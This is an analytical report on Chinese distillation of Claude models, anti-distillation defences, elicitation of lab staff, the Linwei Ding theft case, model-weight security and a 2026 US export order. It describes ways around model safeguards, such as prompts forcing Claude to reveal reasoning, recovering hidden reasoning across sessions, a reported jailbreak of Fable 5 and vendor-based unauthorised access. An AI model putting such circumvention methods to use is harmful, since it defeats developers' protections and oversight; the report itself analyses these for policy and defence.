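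Other evidence points to Claude in general rather than to Fable. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them. A model can learn this directly from Claude's answers, from web pages where people have posted them, or from transcripts sold by a data vendor, so the finding can't show that Moonshot ran the accounts.

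Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, said on 21 July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's design. He cited a new training method that he said got the results of 40 trillion tokens from 20 trillion, and two changes to how the model handles long texts and passes information between its layers. The same report, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), says that Dean Ball of OpenAI conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance, though he attacked the model on other grounds. Ball works for a competitor and had no reason to flatter Moonshot, so his concession is the most useful testimony in the company's favour.

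Two months later, Anthropic's September report supported part of the White House's case. It attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, but it says Moonshot sent most of the customer requests it diverted to Anthropic's Opus models. Most likely, Moonshot did distil Claude on a large scale, mainly from Opus, and K3 also contains a good deal of original engineering. The specific claim about Fable remains unproven.

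### A state or a competitor?

Each of the accused firms sells AI models or products built on them, and needs better models to keep its customers. This commercial motive is enough to explain everything Anthropic has reported. The campaigns concentrated on programming, the use of software tools and long tasks, all of which business customers pay for. DeepSeek also asked Claude for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders, but a chatbot company in China has to satisfy the censors whether or not a ministry is directing it.

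One link to the state is Alibaba's place on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which the company has sued to challenge, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. The listing does not establish who ordered the distillation.

Anthropic judged that one Kimi user was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. This user had asked whether a person tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally, and Moonshot forwarded the question to Claude. Other forwarded traffic contained material from a Chinese police case-management system.

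These cases are alarming because of how Chinese agencies use AI, but they are weak evidence of a government effort to reach Claude. According to Anthropic, the user thought Kimi was answering. A state operation would be unlikely to send military and police questions to an American company that could read them. If anything, Moonshot and DeepSeek exposed their own government's secrets to get training data.

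The state can benefit even if it gave no orders. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights, as Chinese developers often do, which would let anyone, including an army, run the model. A government that wants the abilities of American models may find it cheaper to let its companies compete than to organise an operation. Beijing's public position is that China's AI progress is its own. When asked about Moonshot, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian attributed the progress to "greater self-reliance and strength in science and technology" (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*).

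### Defences and their costs

Identity checks are the obvious defence. In February Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the channels that operators of false accounts most often abused. Stricter checks are harder on students and small companies, who have fewer documents to show than a bank does. They also establish only who opened the account, so someone with a genuine passport can pass the check and sell the login later.

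Laboratories can use pattern detection to examine what accounts do afterwards. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any consultant might send that prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that somebody is collecting training data.

Judging accounts one at a time would produce too many false alarms. If a laboratory had a million accounts and 1,000 were fraudulent, a detector that caught 95% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 950 fraudulent accounts and 9,990 legitimate ones. Fewer than one in ten of the flagged accounts would be fraudulent. Looking for shared payment methods and synchronised timing across accounts helps, because unrelated customers rarely have these in common. But the laboratory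 has to keep and examine records about every customer to find these patterns, and some customers chose a vendor partly because it promised privacy.

A reseller whose accounts Anthropic has closed can move to OpenAI or Google, or reach Claude through a cloud company. Sharing information between laboratories is supposed to prevent this. The three laboratories began exchanging information about distillation in April through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to The Insider. Anthropic has asked Congress to make such exchanges easier, because it believes antitrust rules hinder them among American laboratories. The rules have some justification, because if three dominant suppliers share a list of suspicious customers, an honest company that one of them has misjudged could lose access to all three, with no obvious place to appeal.

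Laboratories can also hide a model's reasoning, which makes its answers less useful for training. The accused firms put a lot of effort into getting around this. Alibaba's fixed instruction was meant to make Claude write out its reasoning before each answer. Anthropic claims that Moonshot found a way to recover the reasoning by replaying material between sessions. OpenAI says it disrupted a similar effort and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

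The limits also affect paying customers. An engineer who can't see how the model reached its answer has more trouble finding mistakes in it, and a hospital's security team may get the same refusal as an attacker. In June 2026 there was a dispute over Fable 5's limited answers. The limits do seem to have deterred at least one operator. Anthropic reports that Zhipu first targeted Fable's cybersecurity abilities, found its defences harder to defeat, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Zhipu still got a capable model, so the defence protected only the best abilities.

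There is some outside evidence that the defences work. In late November unnamed people told Reuters that Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was late partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the Business Times article carrying the report, adds that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. This is better evidence than Anthropic's own claims that its defences succeed, but the same companies face a new American rule on renting advanced chips abroad, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay is due to the safeguards and how much to the rule. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that in the near term the safeguards would mostly affect updates between major releases, while the computing limits would affect the large training runs behind new flagship models.

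Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* is pessimistic about stopping distillation, but a laboratory may not need to stop it entirely. If distillation becomes slow and expensive enough, a Chinese developer will rely on it less, even if some false accounts always remain.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

The campaigns in Anthropic's reports targeted models on general sale. Free Press Journal reports that, according to Anthropic, Alibaba wanted to bring Qwen closer to Mythos Preview's abilities, but the exchanges Anthropic later described were with Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A reseller cannot simply open thousands of accounts for a model that Anthropic offers only to approved organisations.

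In April 2026, people without permission used Mythos Preview, reportedly by getting in through one of Anthropic's outside vendors. No public evidence connects them to a state. Anthropic could vet every organisation in Project Glasswing and still depend on contractors who were not members. An intelligence service could look for the same kind of opening, and it would have more reason than a group of curious outsiders to keep quiet about finding one.

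## Approaches to employees and theft after a refusal

A government that cannot get a model through an outside contractor can try the developer's own staff. No public record shows a state approaching an AI laboratory's employees because the laboratory had refused it a model. The available evidence covers related matters: American counts of approaches to defence contractors, the trial of a Google engineer, experiments on staff training, and assessments of how hard model weights would be to steal.

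### How elicitation works

According to the FBI's guidance for companies, people who use elicitation to collect information rely on otherwise harmless habits that most people have, such as being polite to strangers, wanting to seem well informed and wanting to correct mistakes.

The collector usually starts with research. An engineer's profile on a professional networking site shows their employer, specialism and former colleagues, so the collector can pose as a recruiter or as a researcher in the same field. Britain's National Protective Security Authority, which advises organisations on espionage, runs a campaign about such profiles called Think Before You Link. In October 2023 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's security service, said that Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. Most of those approaches may have failed.

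Flattery gives an engineer a reason to reply. Many people respond to praise for a conference paper by explaining how much more work went into the result.

A shared profession makes technical questions seem natural. Two people who run large computing clusters will have struggled with the same faults. A collector may also share a confidence about "his" company so that the engineer feels obliged to share one in return. The FBI also warns about deliberate errors. A collector might say that a new model must need 8,000 chips to run, and an engineer who would have refused to answer a direct question may correct the number.

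Small favours come next, such as a good dinner or an introduction to somebody useful. Each one is too minor to report, but the engineer gets used to giving something back, and saying no starts to feel rude.

The first paid talk or consultancy assignment often involves nothing secret. It may be a short report on AI trends, written from public sources, for a fee well above its value. The collector then asks for something a little more specific. An engineer who took the money without telling the employer now has something to hide, and the collector can exploit that without making a threat.

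Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in a US court in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of Chinese intelligence, advertised jobs at a fake consultancy and received more than 400 résumés, about 90% of them from American military and government staff with security clearances. He paid some of the people he found to write reports.

The engineer may not have broken any rule until the last steps, and by then may be too embarrassed to report what happened. The approach also looks much like an honest offer, since investment firms pay engineers for their opinions every day. The think-tank representative in Singapore, by contrast, openly asked Anthropic for what he or she wanted.

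### What defence contractors report

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) supervises security at companies with classified contracts and collects their reports of suspicious contacts. In January it announced that résumés were the most common method of attempting to collect information, accounting for 28% of reported attempts (DCSA, 2026). Paid consultations and other approaches to experts made up 21%, and the use of partnerships and supplier relationships 16%. Email was the most common channel, used in 32% of all approaches. Organisations and people from East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 43% of incidents.

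Someone can apply for a job at a laboratory to collect its secrets. They can ask interviewers what the team is working on, and if hired, they become an insider.

These percentages may not describe AI laboratories well. Companies with security clearances must report suspicious contacts, but a laboratory has that duty only if it holds a clearance itself. Collectors who target defence firms also want different technologies, and DCSA lists aeronautic systems among those they most sought. A contractor that generally needs US citizens for classified work will find a résumé from Shanghai suspicious, whereas a laboratory that recruits worldwide receives many such résumés from honest graduates. Even at the contractors, some of the suspicious applicants were probably just looking for work.

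The agency can count only approaches that somebody noticed. A résumé stays in the personnel department's files, but a conversation at a conference leaves no record unless the employee reports it, and the employee never recognises the best elicitation. In-person elicitation therefore probably makes up a larger share of real attempts than of reported ones.

Still, the 21% for experts should worry a laboratory, because its engineers have rare knowledge that outsiders will pay to hear. A collector who wants an hour of an engineer's time can therefore give an ordinary reason for asking.

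### The Linwei Ding case

The most detailed public account of an insider at an AI company concerns Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. He worked on the software that runs Google's supercomputing data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He allegedly copied their contents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

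Other accounts give different figures. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, and Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) describes a jury reviewing over 100 documents. Much of the difference may be because the prosecutors' larger number covers everything confidential that Ding uploaded, only part of which was disputed as a trade secret.

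The trade secrets concerned Google's own AI chips, the machines it builds around another supplier's chips, a special network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. Ding's files could have helped someone build a computer for training frontier models. None of the seven categories in the charges covered model weights, so the files would not have let anyone run Google's existing models.

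#### His links to China

On 13 June 2022, about three weeks after the first upload, the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young AI company, began emailing Ding. The emails indicated that the executive had offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Ding did not tell Google about the company. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and joined meetings with Rongshu's potential investors.

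By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups. He later agreed to give a firm affiliated with MiraclePlus 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital. In November he sent colleagues a document that claimed experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Ding's links to the Chinese state came last, in December 2023, when he prepared an application to a talent programme in Shanghai. China sponsors such programmes to attract researchers abroad, and offers them salaries, laboratory space or research money. Ding wrote that his product would help China have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". An internal memo from the same month described Zhisuan's plan to sell services to government agencies and universities.

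#### How Google found out

Google already had many of the controls that security advisers recommend. It logged file transfers, limited the relevant secrets to staff who needed them, trained everyone to protect confidential information, and restricted network access for employees travelling in China. An automatic alarm compared where an employee scanned a badge with where that employee logged in.

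A later upload exposed Ding. On 2 December 2023, while he was in China, he copied more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies. Google did not yet know about the earlier files. Six days after signing, Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and he resigned on 26 December.

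Around 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his access and searched his past activity, and only then found the uploads of 2022 and 2023, more than 19 months after the first one. Google's investigators also watched footage of another employee scanning his badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China. That employee, an intern according to Mint, said Ding had asked for the favour. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

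#### Verdict, acquittal and sentence

On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an FBI official who said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". His lawyers had argued that there was no evidence he meant to use the documents, either for his company or for the Chinese government.

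In August, less than seven months after the verdict, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned that part of it and acquitted Ding of espionage. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his reasons. Nobody at the trial had linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government, or shown that he planned to give it any secrets. At most, by the last months of 2023, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The charged thefts had ended in April 2023, so this intent came too late to prove espionage.

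The theft convictions stood. Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, while Ding asked for home confinement (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less a day and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was only zero to six months, which the judge thought did not reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). That is slightly more than the basic salary Rongshu had offered him for one year.

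The US government still treats the case as a matter of national security. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

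The case does not prove that China runs spies inside American AI companies, though it is often cited as proof. The government "proved a theft and did not prove a state", according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Nobody has produced evidence that an intelligence officer approached Ding, and his uploads began before the first known email about a job in China. He seems to have acted because he saw a chance to become rich.

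The case is better evidence about the defences. An engineer with a legitimate job and an ordinary laptop copied confidential files for almost a year at a company with more security staff than most laboratories have employees. The engineer also pitched the stolen technology at a public conference. A trained spy with a patient employer could presumably steal as much and would be less likely to promote it in public.

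### Does training help staff resist deception?

Companies usually respond to such risks by training employees. Researchers know little about whether training works against elicitation, but they have repeatedly tested it against phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or giving up a password.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten rounds of fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees. Some of those who clicked got one of several forms of training on the spot, and a control group got none. On average, the trained employees fell for later emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The hospital's annual security course did no better, since employees who had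 taken it recently were about as likely to click as those who had taken it long before.

The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about updating their Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on one about changes to the holiday policy. Most people closed the training page within a minute. Those who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to click later, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

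An attacker can usually try many employees, so a small reduction in each person's risk does little to protect the company. If 20 employees each have a 10% chance of falling for an approach, the chance that at least one does is 88%. If training lowers each person's risk to 8.3%, the attacker's chance of success is still 82%.

The earlier *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a long field study at a large company, found that voluntary training after a click did not help employees recognise later phishing emails. In the group offered training, 801 employees clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the group without it. According to the study, such training could make people more susceptible, perhaps because some employees take it as a sign that the company is protecting them. The study did not test compulsory training.

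*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024) offers a possible explanation for the mixed results. In a study of employees at another company, training helped because the fake emails periodically reminded them of the threat. Employees had little time for the training material, saw little use in it, and rarely read it.

None of these experiments involved meeting anyone. A phishing email needs one careless click, while elicitation may take months and give an employee many chances to become suspicious and talk to a colleague. But a company can't filter conversations the way it filters email. A human collector also adapts to the target, and if the holiday-policy email is any guide, a well-chosen approach matters more than the target's training.

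If reminders are the useful part of phishing training, a laboratory might get more from a five-minute conversation before an employee travels than from an annual hour-long course. This is an extrapolation from email, and nobody seems to have tested it on elicitation. A laboratory could do so by hiring people to approach its staff at conferences under false names, with the staff's general consent, and recording how many employees reported the contact.

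### How well the laboratories protect the weights

An employee who agrees to help a foreign state still has to get the weights out of the laboratory. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), published by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
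|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs with a few days and up to about $1,000 | Basic protections |
| SL2 | A skilled individual with several weeks and about $10,000 | The usual practice of a well-run technology company |
| SL3 | Criminal groups of about ten experts with $1 million, and insiders | Few copies of the weights, fewer staff with access, close monitoring |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking units: about 100 people, a year and $10 million | Isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and of data leaving the network |
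| SL5 | A capable state's top-priority operations: about 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion | Defences at the limit of what is technically possible, developed with government help |

Attackers at the two highest levels have powers that no criminal group can buy. A state can order a supplier to alter a component, tap a communications cable, or place somebody in a job years before it needs them. These powers, along with money and expertise, help explain why a company that can keep out criminals may fail against an intelligence service.

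Because model weights are so large, a developer can make them slow to steal by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and each customer's session needs 400 bytes of text a second. A connection just fast enough for 1,000 sessions would need about 58 days to transfer the weights, and customers would notice the disruption if a thief used all of it. A connection for a million sessions could transfer them in under an hour and a half. A restricted model with few users is therefore easier to protect than a popular one, as long as the two don't share weights.

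#### The Financial Times report

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the claim, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The public does not know who made the assessments, when, or which of the companies' systems they covered.

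Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, gave a similar judgement. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as The Free Press Journal (2026) reports, and considers this far below what a company would need against China. Rosen is now research director at a think tank on AI policy, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, and argues for more government involvement. Her rating may be right, but it supports a policy she wants.

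The best support for the report comes from Anthropic. In its August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. It added that no leading AI developer had reached the required level, although it was investing in stronger protection. The admission is credible because a company rarely gains customers by disclosing such a weakness. The claim about competitors is less credible, because Anthropic cannot see most of their defences and benefits if its own weakness looks normal.

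The admission about insiders also fits the lower end of the rating. RAND says a level 3 company should be able to stop insiders, so a company that cannot yet stop sophisticated insiders may not have fully reached that level.

In response to the Financial Times report, Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that governments and companies needed to keep working together. It did not dispute the rating in the comments other outlets published. Those outlets published no reply from OpenAI, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded immediately to Reuters.

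The report appeared two days after the US National Security Agency warned that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a serious threat to encryption. The agency and other officials said in a joint statement that the danger was not immediate and widespread. But if a laboratory's software can break some of the codes that protect banks and governments, as US officials claim, a foreign state has much more reason to steal it.

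Theft of this kind may already have happened. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes an April 2025 study by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Officials and data-centre operators told them that someone had attacked a leading American company's AI data centre and stolen intellectual property. The brothers named neither the company nor the thief, and TIME does not say that model weights were taken. The claim is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

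### Controls on insiders and what they cost

Most insider controls are designed to limit the damage from the few employees who will eventually make a bad decision. The simplest is need-to-know access, which restricts a file or a copy of the weights to people whose work requires it. This gives a collector fewer useful people to approach. Google applied this rule to the secrets Ding took, but his job required access to them, so the rule did not stop him.

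This control slows researchers down. An engineer trying to explain why a model behaves strangely may need to look at another team's code, and will have to wait for permission or give up. Laboratories also get ideas from people who look into other teams' projects, which this control makes harder.

Two-person control requires a second employee to approve a dangerous act, such as copying the weights to another machine. A collector then has to corrupt two people, or one who has a careless colleague. The intern who scanned Ding's badge shows how easy it is to find a careless colleague. Colleagues also do each other favours, and an approver who gets 30 requests a day will soon stop reading them.

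Requiring a second signature suits rare acts. A laboratory's staff run experiments on its models all day, and getting approval for each one would be intolerable. Very few employees ever need to move a complete copy of the weights out of a protected system, so a rule that covers only such transfers would take little research time while blocking the most damaging theft.

Monitoring catches some of what the other controls miss, if someone reviews the results. Google had logged Ding's uploads, but its investigators connected them only after he had resigned. A system that examined unusual transfers within a week, and compared them with travel and outside employment, might have caught him in the summer of 2022. It would also have flagged many employees for harmless transfers, such as backing up personal photographs.

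Going beyond level 3 would cost more. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Rosen said companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and limit employees' access, which could slow the development of their models. In World Journal's account, she warned of a real economic cost. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of that cost, so both laboratories that call such controls unaffordable and experts who call them necessary are relying on judgement.

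Competition makes that delay harder to accept, because a laboratory that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, while every laboratory would suffer if a foreign state stole a dangerous model. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A legal requirement would spread the delay more evenly among American companies, but it would not apply to their Chinese competitors.

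Laboratories can reasonably start by keeping fewer copies of the weights, requiring a second approval to move them, and quickly reviewing unusual transfers, because these measures are easy to adopt. Isolation is easier to justify for an unreleased model with dangerous abilities than for one that millions of people use.

None of this prevents an engineer from describing an idea over dinner. Protection against elicitation depends on employees reporting strange approaches, and they will do that only if they expect the company to welcome it.

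### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Employees from China face the most suspicion of insider theft. They may face a risk that their colleagues do not, because the Chinese state can put pressure on relatives at home. A laboratory would be naive to ignore this, but most of these employees will never steal anything. If a laboratory had 500 Chinese-born employees and one was a spy, a rule excluding them all would punish 499 innocent people and would not stop a spy born in the United States.

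The US government has made mistakes of this kind. Under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme begun in 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage, prosecutors charged the Chinese Canadian researcher Anming Hu with fraud. A judge acquitted him of all charges in September 2021, after an earlier trial ended without a verdict. Axios' *Chinese researcher accused of spying under China Initiative acquitted of charges* (2021) reports that FBI agents spied on Hu and his family for nearly two years and told his bosses he had ties to the Chinese military. The department ended the programme in 2022, after widespread complaints of racial profiling.

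Even Ding's judge had similar doubts, though Ding turned out to be a thief. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 Chhabria indicated he would probably let the espionage charges go to trial, but added that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case over a different country.

Unfair suspicion also weakens security. A laboratory needs to hear from a Chinese-born engineer who receives an odd consultancy offer from Shenzhen. If she thinks she will lose access to her project for reporting it, she has a good reason to delete the message and tell nobody. Broad exclusion, like the kind Washington imposed on foreign staff in June 2026, also deprives a laboratory of the work of people it hired because they were hard to replace.

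Nationality would have been a poor guide in Ding's case too. He had lived in the United States since 2010 and had been a permanent resident since 2021, a status that US export rules generally treat like citizenship. His conduct was a better warning sign. He spent five months in China while a start-up there presented him to investors, ran a second company without telling his employer, and had somebody else scan his badge. A laboratory can look for such conduct in all employees with access to its secrets, wherever they were born.

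## The June 2026 export order

In June 2026 the US government applied a nationality test on a far larger scale than any laboratory could. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and 18 days later it withdrew the order. The episode is unusually well documented. Bloomberg saw the letters that imposed and then eased the order, Anthropic published two accounts, and an official answered questions in Congress, but the government has not published the evidence behind the order.

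### From the order to its withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, or risk criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

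Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* points out that a ban by location would have been easier to apply, because an internet address usually shows roughly where a user is but doesn't show the user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that many business customers have built Claude into their own software and might have had to establish the nationality of every employee and contractor whose work that software passed to the model.

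On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). About 200 organisations had been using Mythos models earlier that month, so many, including the foreign ones, were still waiting for access. The public version, Fable 5, stayed unavailable until 1 July, the day after Lutnick lifted the controls.

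According to Lutnick's letter of 30 June, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter contains no criteria for doing so and does not provide for a hearing or appeal.

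According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. None of the published commitments concerns foreign customers, though the order was entirely about them.

### The reported reason

The first letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Officials told Anthropic that they knew of a method, found by researchers at Amazon, for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, claimed that the method could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor faults that other models could also find.

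The public evidence favours Anthropic on this point. The company reported that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most worrying result. If that is right, everything in the Amazon report that the order withheld from China was already available from a Chinese company. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading.

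Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reports. He did not describe the evaluation, and he confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order.

No known foreign request prompted the order. Officials may have had the Singapore approach of April in mind, but nothing public connects it to the order.

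### Is using a model an export?

The Export Administration Regulations set out which goods, software and technology need a licence before they leave the United States. Kessler's bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), administers them. Writing a new rule usually takes months, but BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter that requires a licence for a particular item from then on. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig called the June order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

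The order covered Anthropic's own staff because of a rule on deemed exports. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the rule treats this as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents are exempt. An engineer in San Francisco on a work visa therefore lost access, while a colleague with a green card could keep it. Such a rule would not have stopped Linwei Ding, who had a green card when he copied Google's files.

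Whether the regulations apply to AI models depends on what the government claims to control. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between a model's weights, its answers and access to the running model.

Weights fit the law best, because a person who has them has the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights alone would affect only foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards. The regulations also cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks might count as such information. That would justify blocking such answers, but it is a weak basis for blocking a French accountant's questions about spreadsheets.

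Access is the hardest to defend as an export. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power is not an export, because the provider sends the customer no software or technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user is in much the same position, sending a question and getting an answer without seeing the weights or the code. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic complains. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an expert can, with time, partly reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation is therefore a better argument for changing the law than for reading the current law to cover access.

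Congress seems to have had the same doubt. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported and which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The bill has not become law. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a judge to decide the question.

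### Nationality as a test

A legal bar has advantages over a company's own refusal. If Anthropic's staff cannot lawfully grant access, a foreign official gains little by flattering them at a conference or reminding them of an investment. The company also doesn't have to tell a friendly government that it trusts another government more.

The June order offered less of this advantage than it seems to, because it allowed exceptions. Anthropic could apply for a licence, so the Commerce Department could still approve access. When Japan lost access, its finance minister asked Washington for an explanation. Officials may also be easier to bargain with than a laboratory, since a foreign government can offer Washington concessions on trade or defence that would be of no use to Anthropic. The order applied only to Anthropic, so other governments could still turn to OpenAI, as the European Commission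 had done in May.

A bar on official access also doesn't stop governments from using resellers, false accounts or theft. It may make these routes more attractive, since a government that knows it can't get permission has less to lose by trying them.

Critics objected most to the order's use of nationality as the test. Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues that it sorts people by passport rather than by threat. The order covered a British or French engineer defending a hospital's network but not an American criminal. A former US official quoted by the New York Times called it "absurd" that American policy allowed advanced chips to go to China while stopping Canadians in the United States from using a leading model. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so the order treated the other 96% as a risk to exclude a few hostile governments and criminal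 groups.

The test was also too narrow. According to Harvard Law Review, the definition treats a company as foreign if it was not incorporated in the United States. A Chinese group's American subsidiary, staffed by US citizens, would apparently have passed. Anthropic's ownership rule excludes that subsidiary and admits the British engineer, so it fits the government's stated worry better than the order did.

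Nationality is still some evidence of risk, because a few governments can compel their citizens to help them. That is a reason to examine applicants from those countries, but Lutnick's letter applied its restriction to the whole world. The rule it cited concerns military intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China and Russia.

Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, warned that the order would persuade Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). This is plausible if such orders become common, but there is no public count of people leaving because of this one.

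Christakis also offers the best defence of the officials. They had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable for everybody, and they probably used export law because no other American law clearly let them recall a model at once. Emergency economic powers require a threat from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production. Export law distinguishes between Americans and foreigners even if the official using it has no interest in doing so. In the 1990s the American government likewise restricted exports of strong encryption while Americans could still use it.

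This explains the order's wording on 12 June well, but not what happened on 26 June. When officials began to relax the order, they approved only American organisations, although they could have approved the British and Japanese institutions that already had Mythos. Checking a domestic list may have been quicker, but by then officials were choosing whom to admit, and every foreign partner had to wait.

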